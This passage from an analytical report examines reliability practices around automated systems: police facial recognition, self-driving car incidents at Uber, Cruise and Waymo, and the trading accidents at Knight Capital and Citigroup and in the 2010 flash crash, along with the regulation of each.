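Some critics would object even if the software never made a mistake. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* argues that live cameras treat every passer-by as a suspect who has to prove that the police don't want them. In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, placing cameras on the approaches to a political march in London. The force said it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety, but campaigners replied that nobody should have to pass an identity check to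 speak.

Police and ministers answer that the cameras have helped to arrest people wanted for rape and kidnap, that software deletes everyone else's data almost immediately, and that officers make the final decision. Those are good answers to worries about errors or careless handling of data, but not to the objection that the state should not check the identity of people it has no reason to suspect. Greater accuracy may even strengthen that objection, because a government that wanted to track its opponents would find a reliable system much more useful than the one that failed in Cardiff.

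The reliability condition cannot settle this dispute, because it concerns only whether an organisation catches and contains its errors. The trial at London's railway stations produced one false alert and no wrongful arrest, so on that measure it did no serious harm. It also cost more than £320,000, used nearly 100 hours of police time, and scanned half a million faces without catching anyone. Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner who is now a director of a company that sells face recognition to shops, said police ought to show that such use was proportionate, and that this trial did not appear to have been "very fruitful".

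## Self-driving cars: remote staff and learning from incidents

Nobody outside a driverless car can check its decisions at 45 miles an hour, when it covers 66 feet every second, whereas a police operator can compare two faces for as long as the person stays in sight. The people in the combined organisation therefore do most of their work before the car sets off, once it has stopped, or after something has gone wrong. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all done this work for cars on American streets, with very different results.

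### Who does what when a car gets stuck

Engineers decide in advance on which roads and in what weather a driverless taxi may drive, and how it should behave in situations such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, programs its cars to treat failed lights as a four-way stop. When the software has low confidence in what to do, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who checks the sensor data and answers. If the car still cannot move, fleet managers send a crew to fetch it. Safety reviewers later study the recording, and engineers change the software if they find a fault. Regulators can demand reports, press for repairs or take the cars off the road.

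Waymo's remote assistants respond only when a car sends a request, and the software may reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services.

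A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a remote assistant at an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would make remote steering dangerous, but it matters much less when the assistant is responding to a request from a car that has already stopped.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the answers seven companies gave about their remote staff. Average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. No federal standard covers any of this. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good safety record is due to the software and how much to the staff. The reliability condition applies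 to the software and staff together, so a company could meet it with mediocre software and excellent staff, but might stop meeting it if its fleet grew faster than its staff.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, also investigated the company. The timeline of the crash comes from the car's own data, which appear in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

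| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the path | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the path | Software detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
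| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the path | Alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and started again as if she had just appeared. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

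Engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. They relied on the driver to handle real emergencies, but the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began. If the software calculated after the delay that its permitted braking could not prevent a crash, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The Volvo that Uber had adapted came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked,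 but Uber had removed a safeguard without fully replacing it.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. They had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in under a year, which should have told them the problem was common. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed this driver's recordings.

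Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its trainers taught drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. So some of the staff knew about a common hazard that the software's designers had not provided for. A working system for reporting near misses would have had a good chance of getting that knowledge to the designers.

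Uber stopped all road testing the next day. When it resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour, each car again carried two people. A camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the developers and let any employee ask for testing to stop. In the company's own simulation, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber could have put a second person in the car and watched the recordings before the fatal crash, since neither needed new technology.

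### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian while driving without a safety driver. A hit-and-run driver had struck her first and thrown her into the car's path. Cruise said the car could not have avoided hitting her. But the software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and after stopping, the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

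Companies often program a self-driving car to pull over when something goes wrong, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise's car pulled over after misjudging where the woman was. Like the pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs into the path of crossing traffic, it carried out a standard safety manoeuvre when it was dangerous to do so.

The response to an accident involving a Waymo car in Santa Monica was better. The car braked, struck a schoolchild and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. Someone could therefore assess the situation before the car moved again, though this was easier because the child had walked away with minor injuries.

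Cruise made matters worse in its dealings with regulators. Staff tried to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, but because of a poor internet connection the officials saw only part of it, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). The staff were relying on the video and did not describe the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive them.

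California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had left out, as Self Drive News reports. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Cruise paid the injured woman a settlement, California fined the company, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Cruise had reasons of the kind Sagan described to fear giving a frank account of the crash, but its incomplete account probably harmed the company more than the crash alone would have. Regulators cannot rely on companies to foresee this, so they need to receive the full recording routinely rather than depend on a video call working well.

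### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95 per cent.

Waymo estimates the human rate from police reports in the places where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

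The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that the researchers judged serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent. It ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, based on few crashes. A study of insurance claims by Di Lillo and colleagues, reviewed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), also found substantial reductions.

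Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects the main objections. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. Both also doubt that miles driven with old software are good evidence about the current version. Koopman suggests that companies restart their mileage count after each major update.

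Excluding freeways from the human figures partly answers Liu. The airbag data help answer the objection about empty cars, because whether an airbag deploys in either vehicle depends more on the force of the crash than on the number of passengers. Crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent. The objection about software is harder to answer because, although Waymo tests every major update before release, a long record under earlier versions cannot rule out a new fault in the next one.

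Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One of Zipper's sources calculates that this is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But that average would mean 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and the difference could easily be chance. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that, on a wide range of measures, Waymo's cars endanger people 80 to 90 per cent less often than human drivers.

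The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the average driver does. Nobody can calculate this for its competitors, because they do not publish the miles they drive. Accident counts alone can be badly misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

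### When every car needs help at once

A low crash rate is weak evidence of how well an organisation copes when many of its cars run into the same difficulty. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each needs one minute of help every ten hours (600 minutes). On average, that keeps 1,000 ÷ 600, or about 1.7, assistants busy. Requests sometimes bunch together, but if they arrive at random, six assistants can answer more than 99 per cent of them immediately.

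If a blackout makes each car request help six times an hour, the company needs 100 assistants. With only six assistants, it can release six cars a minute, and each drives for nine minutes before it has to stop again. The number of moving cars therefore settles at about 54, and the rest are receiving help or waiting for it.

| Assistants on duty in the blackout | Requests answered per hour | Cars moving, out of 1,000 |
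|---|---|---|
| 6 | 360 | 54 |
| 23, Waymo's ratio in February 2026 | 1,380 | 207 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 900 |

These figures are illustrative, since the companies don't disclose how often cars request help or how long the requests last. But they show how a company can look well staffed for years and then fail within half an hour. Normal staffing is based on the assumption that cars need help independently of one another, which is false during a blackout.

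On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that some requested confirmation, which created a backlog. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

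The same surge slowed Waymo's hotline for the emergency services, so firefighters and police had trouble reaching the people who could move the cars. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the worldwide number of each two weeks earlier.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Extra assistants would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, and an assistant handling one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

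Waymo has since changed its software across the fleet, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise problems. Changing the software is the cheapest remedy. In the example, reducing the requests from six an hour to one would cut the number of assistants needed from 100 to about 17. But people would then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the company needs evidence that the cars make the right choice without help. Managers can also suspend the service before stationary cars fill the streets, but they need somewhere to send the cars, because stopping a thousand of them where they are would create the jam that managers are trying to prevent.

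### How one incident changes a whole fleet

Human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes. Someone who drives past a stopped school bus may get a fine and take more care in future, but other drivers learn nothing from it. A robotaxi company can study the recording of one such mistake, reproduce the scene in simulation, revise the software and send the new version to every car. If the fault affects safety, the company also files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency. A recall for a software fault can be carried out through an update, without a visit to a garage.

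Each of these steps can fail. Reviewers may not hear of the incident, or may misunderstand its cause. Engineers may correct the car's behaviour in the exact scene recorded but not in a slightly different one. An update may introduce a new fault, which then reaches the whole fleet as quickly as the repair.

Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates several of these problems. Texas officials counted at least 19 times that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo announced a recall in December 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its latest fixes were sufficient and refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

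In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The NTSB reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, but the human check had led a car that had already stopped to pass the bus. The following month Waymo told Senator Markey that its software could reject an assistant's suggestions, but in Austin the software had followed a wrong one.

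Markey's office asked whether the remote assistant lacked an American driving licence. The assistant was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff is unlikely to explain the incident. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers still break this rule after decades to learn it, though that does not excuse Waymo. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concludes that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

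Waymo did pause its freeway rides when a similar pattern appeared there. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The company also recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. In its filing, it said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the roadworks. Freeway rides resumed in July with new software.

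On 5 November three more cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market but continued to test there with trained staff behind the wheel.

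Seven identical cars made the same mistake on the same day in May, a correlated failure of the kind Scharre warned about. Waymo's prompt nationwide pause in November was sensible, because a fault in a Californian car was probably also in the Texan ones.

The freeway ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because Waymo's human comparison excludes freeways and none of the cars in the construction zone hit anybody. These were near misses, which crash statistics do not count. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including driving through red lights and into oncoming traffic. Waymo called them largely isolated incidents. An organisation preoccupied with failure would study each one, however isolated it looked, and would want to hear about it before a video spread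 online. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo during the incident with the company's cars.

Waymo's record of learning from incidents is therefore mixed. It publishes its crash data, halts services and can correct thousands of cars at once, all of which it does much better than Uber or Cruise did. But twice it put a repair into service and the same kind of fault returned. A stronger test of such a repair would use arrangements of cones and lights, or of buses and stop arms, that the engineers who wrote it had never seen.

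### Rules for companies instead of drivers

In the United States, NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can require recalls, while the states regulate driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driving system before it carries passengers. Since 2021 companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but not the miles their vehicles drive. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the IIHS wants mileage reporting to be compulsory, and that legislation on self-driving cars has stalled in Congress.

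Crash reports were meant mainly to help NHTSA find defects. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using such data to make stronger claims than they support. To judge how well a company learns, a regulator would also need other records, such as near misses, requests for remote help, how long cars waited for an answer, and whether a fault returned after its repair.

California goes further. A company needs permits from the DMV to test and deploy driverless cars, and the DMV can suspend them. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can also restrict part of a service, and police can cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Suspension ended all of Cruise's driverless operations in the state, whereas a partial restriction took Waymo off the freeways but left it on city streets, where its record is good.

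The DMV will lift that restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The state used to let the company drive on freeways until something went wrong. It now requires evidence first, which is close to the assurance version of Dietterich's rule.

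Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets requirements from the start for the organisations behind self-driving vehicles. A company seeking government authorisation for a vehicle (the "authorised self-driving entity") must be of good repute and financially sound, and must take responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal throughout its use. Where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it, a licensed operator must also detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The failures during San Francisco's blackout were more in this duty to detect and respond than in the company's duty to keep the vehicle safe and legal.

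Under the Act, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. Uber's test car could not have qualified, because it relied on its driver to brake in an emergency, but a car that occasionally sends questions to a remote assistant could.

The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's analysis, which compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it lacks the data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, so its large reduction in crashes would not by itself prove that it met the British standard.

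Two other parts of the Act address the kind of secrecy that brought down Cruise. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The Act itself sets no minimum number of remote assistants per car. Ministers have aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, and until then nobody will know how strictly regulators will test an operator's plans for a night when every car needs help.

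## Algorithmic trading: limits and halts faster than people

A remote assistant can usually take a few seconds to respond to a stopped car, but a faulty trading program can lose millions of dollars while people are still working out what is wrong. In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. The people responsible therefore have to do most of their work before trading starts, by testing the software and setting limits at which other software will stop it. The accidents at Knight Capital and Citigroup involved ordinary programs, not AI that learns from data, but they still show what happens when a tightly coupled system goes wrong.

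### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 an error that lasted about 45 minutes cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders from another part of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The function would no longer stop when a parent order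 was complete, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

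The programme opened on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares had already been traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

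Senior staff soon saw a very large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. Several sources fed this account, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

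The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

### How soon a limit would have acted

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. Its unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If losses and positions had both grown steadily, automatic limits would have stopped the router after the following times.

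| Limit | Time until it stops the router |
|---|---|
| Position of $2 million | 0.8 seconds |
| Loss of $1 million | 6 seconds |
| Loss of $10 million | 59 seconds |
| Loss of $50 million | 4.9 minutes |

The times for the loss limits are rough because Knight probably lost some of the money later, while getting rid of the shares. A position limit is easier to judge, since every unwanted trade added to the position. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The screen staff used to monitor positions did not show the limits, raised no alarm when a position exceeded one, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If software had enforced the $2 million limit, the accident would probably have been over within seconds.

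### Which practices were missing

Each of the failures at Knight corresponds to one of the practices that researchers found in high-reliability organisations.

| What happened at Knight | Missing practice |
|---|---|
| Staff left unused code on live servers, did not retest it, and did not check the eighth server | Preoccupation with failure |
| In October 2011 a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million; Knight guarded against that exact mistake and did not ask what else could send wrong orders | Reluctance to simplify |
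| Staff did not read 97 error messages, and their monitoring screen lagged behind the market | Sensitivity to operations |
| Knight had no procedures for a serious incident, so staff experimented on a live system | Commitment to resilience |
| Technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router | Halt authority |

Knight let its technical experts handle the emergency, in line with the principle of deference to expertise. But they tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the router, even though suspecting a fault was enough reason to stop it.

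The table does not prove that the practices would have saved Knight, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can find a missing practice to fit each cause. The emails are better evidence. They arrived over 89 minutes, about twice as long as the accident lasted, so staff in the habit of following up odd messages would have had time to find the eighth server and prevent the accident. Once trading began, even excellent staff who disconnected the router in two minutes would have lost about $20 million at the average rate, so only software could have kept the loss small.

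### The controls, from testing to circuit breakers

A firm's first chance to catch an error is to test the program before release. Conformance tests check that the program communicates properly with the exchange. Simulations run it on past or invented market data, including data for crises. The firm then releases it gradually, starting with small trades that staff examine closely. Knight also released its code in stages, but a staged release does little good unless somebody checks each stage.

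The next control is software that checks each order just before it leaves the firm. It compares the order's price and size with fixed limits, or with the number of shares that usually trade in a day, and looks for duplicates. A hard block rejects the order, while a soft block shows a warning that the trader can override. These checks can miss a fault like Knight's, in which each child order may look normal but the firm sends millions of them.

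Position and loss limits catch that kind of fault because they apply to the total. They need to count orders sent but not yet filled, or a fast program can commit the firm to far more than the limit allows. Knight had limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits didn't count such orders.

A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. It works against unforeseen faults because the person pressing it does not need to know the cause. But it does not undo trades, so it does not restore safety the way calling off a carrier landing does. If Knight had used one at 10:15, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

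Exchanges control the last safeguard, the circuit breaker, which pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far too fast. It protects the market more than the firm that made the mistake, which may already have lost a great deal of money.

### What the law requires

The SEC had made many of these controls compulsory before Knight's accident through Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

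The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rule, but it had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of what the accident had cost, so the prospect of another accident gave firms a much stronger reason to improve.

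The European Union's equivalent is a technical standard called RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires firms to test their algorithms, release them under controlled conditions, check orders before and after trading, and assess their own compliance. Compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithms work. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

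The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in August 2025, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before trading, and many ran these checks on an internal server so that an order that failed could not leave the firm. Firms generally released new algorithms slowly, and before using an algorithm in a new market, some reviewed it in full even if it had run for years elsewhere.

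The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the software. Some compliance staff knew too little to challenge the traders. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control, and others ran simulations that covered too few kinds of market. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulations. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required formal attestations from two of the ten firms to make sure they improved.

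The review is encouraging, but the FCA worked mainly from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with a data request and some meetings. Knight had also concluded in its own documents that it complied. A regulator could learn more by sending a harmless faulty order through a firm's test system and timing how long the firm took to stop it.

### How Citigroup's warnings failed

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight when one of its London traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

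The trader checked the order's value in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's price. A data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The warning about the total value gave no figure, only a message that it was unavailable because market data were missing. Without scrolling down, the trader overrode every soft warning at once. A final box gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

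| Stage | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| As the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected some orders | 284 | $189 billion |
| After the trading system suspended others | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3 per cent of the original order. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped more than half of the order. The trading system suspended most of the rest and split what remained into small pieces to sell over the day. But London had no hard block on the total value of a group of orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in London it would have cancelled the whole order. During the market turmoil of March 2020, Citigroup had also relaxed the control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold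 from 5 to 15 per cent. Nobody had reviewed the change in the two years since.

The people assigned to watch for errors did not stop this one. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. When European shares fell, staff on that desk called colleagues and checked the newswires to find out why, and did not at first suspect their own firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a second team's software hid 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

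The trader eventually caught the mistake, but only with information missing from the faulty display. A separate risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet on rising prices. The trader cancelled the order after several attempts, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

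The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it £33.9 million. The PRA and Citigroup's internal auditors had both repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. But in June 2018 the auditors also rated the controls in this part of the business 79 per cent effective overall and said the trend was improving. An average like this can hide the fact that the most important control is missing. Citigroup also tested each system separately instead of following a trade through all of them, so its tests were unlikely to show how a missing price in one system would affect the checks in the next.

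### The flash crash

Better internal limits would have saved both Knight and Citigroup from serious losses. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour, and nobody has traced the crash to a single broken program. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before ending the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

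Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gave the official explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

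High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

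A simplified calculation shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale. Total trading then settles at 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute, of which the program sells 9 per cent. If nobody resells the contracts (*m* = 1), the program sells about 990 a minute. If each changes hands ten times, it sells 9,000. If each changes hands twelve times, the total never settles, and sales keep growing until there are no buyers left, even though every program is working as its owner intended.

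By 2:45:28 the number of contracts buyers were offering to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of the morning's level. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then detected that automatic sell orders were about to push the price down by more than a set amount, and stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new price. The price then steadied and began to recover.

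The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. The CFTC and SEC staff found that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell sharply. Each firm was sensibly limiting its own risk, but together they removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them. The SEC later worked with the exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares too.

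### Competing explanations

The CME disputed the official explanation. In a response reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), it argued that the sale was a legitimate hedge, made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of volume while it was under way, and began after the market had turned pessimistic.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined every trade in these futures on the day of the crash and the three days before. The high-frequency traders' programs did not change how they traded when prices fell. But those traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. This weakens the CME's argument, because a sale can be a small part of trading volume and still be far more than anyone is willing to hold. But the study doesn't independently confirm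 the official account, since the official investigators had used an early version of it.

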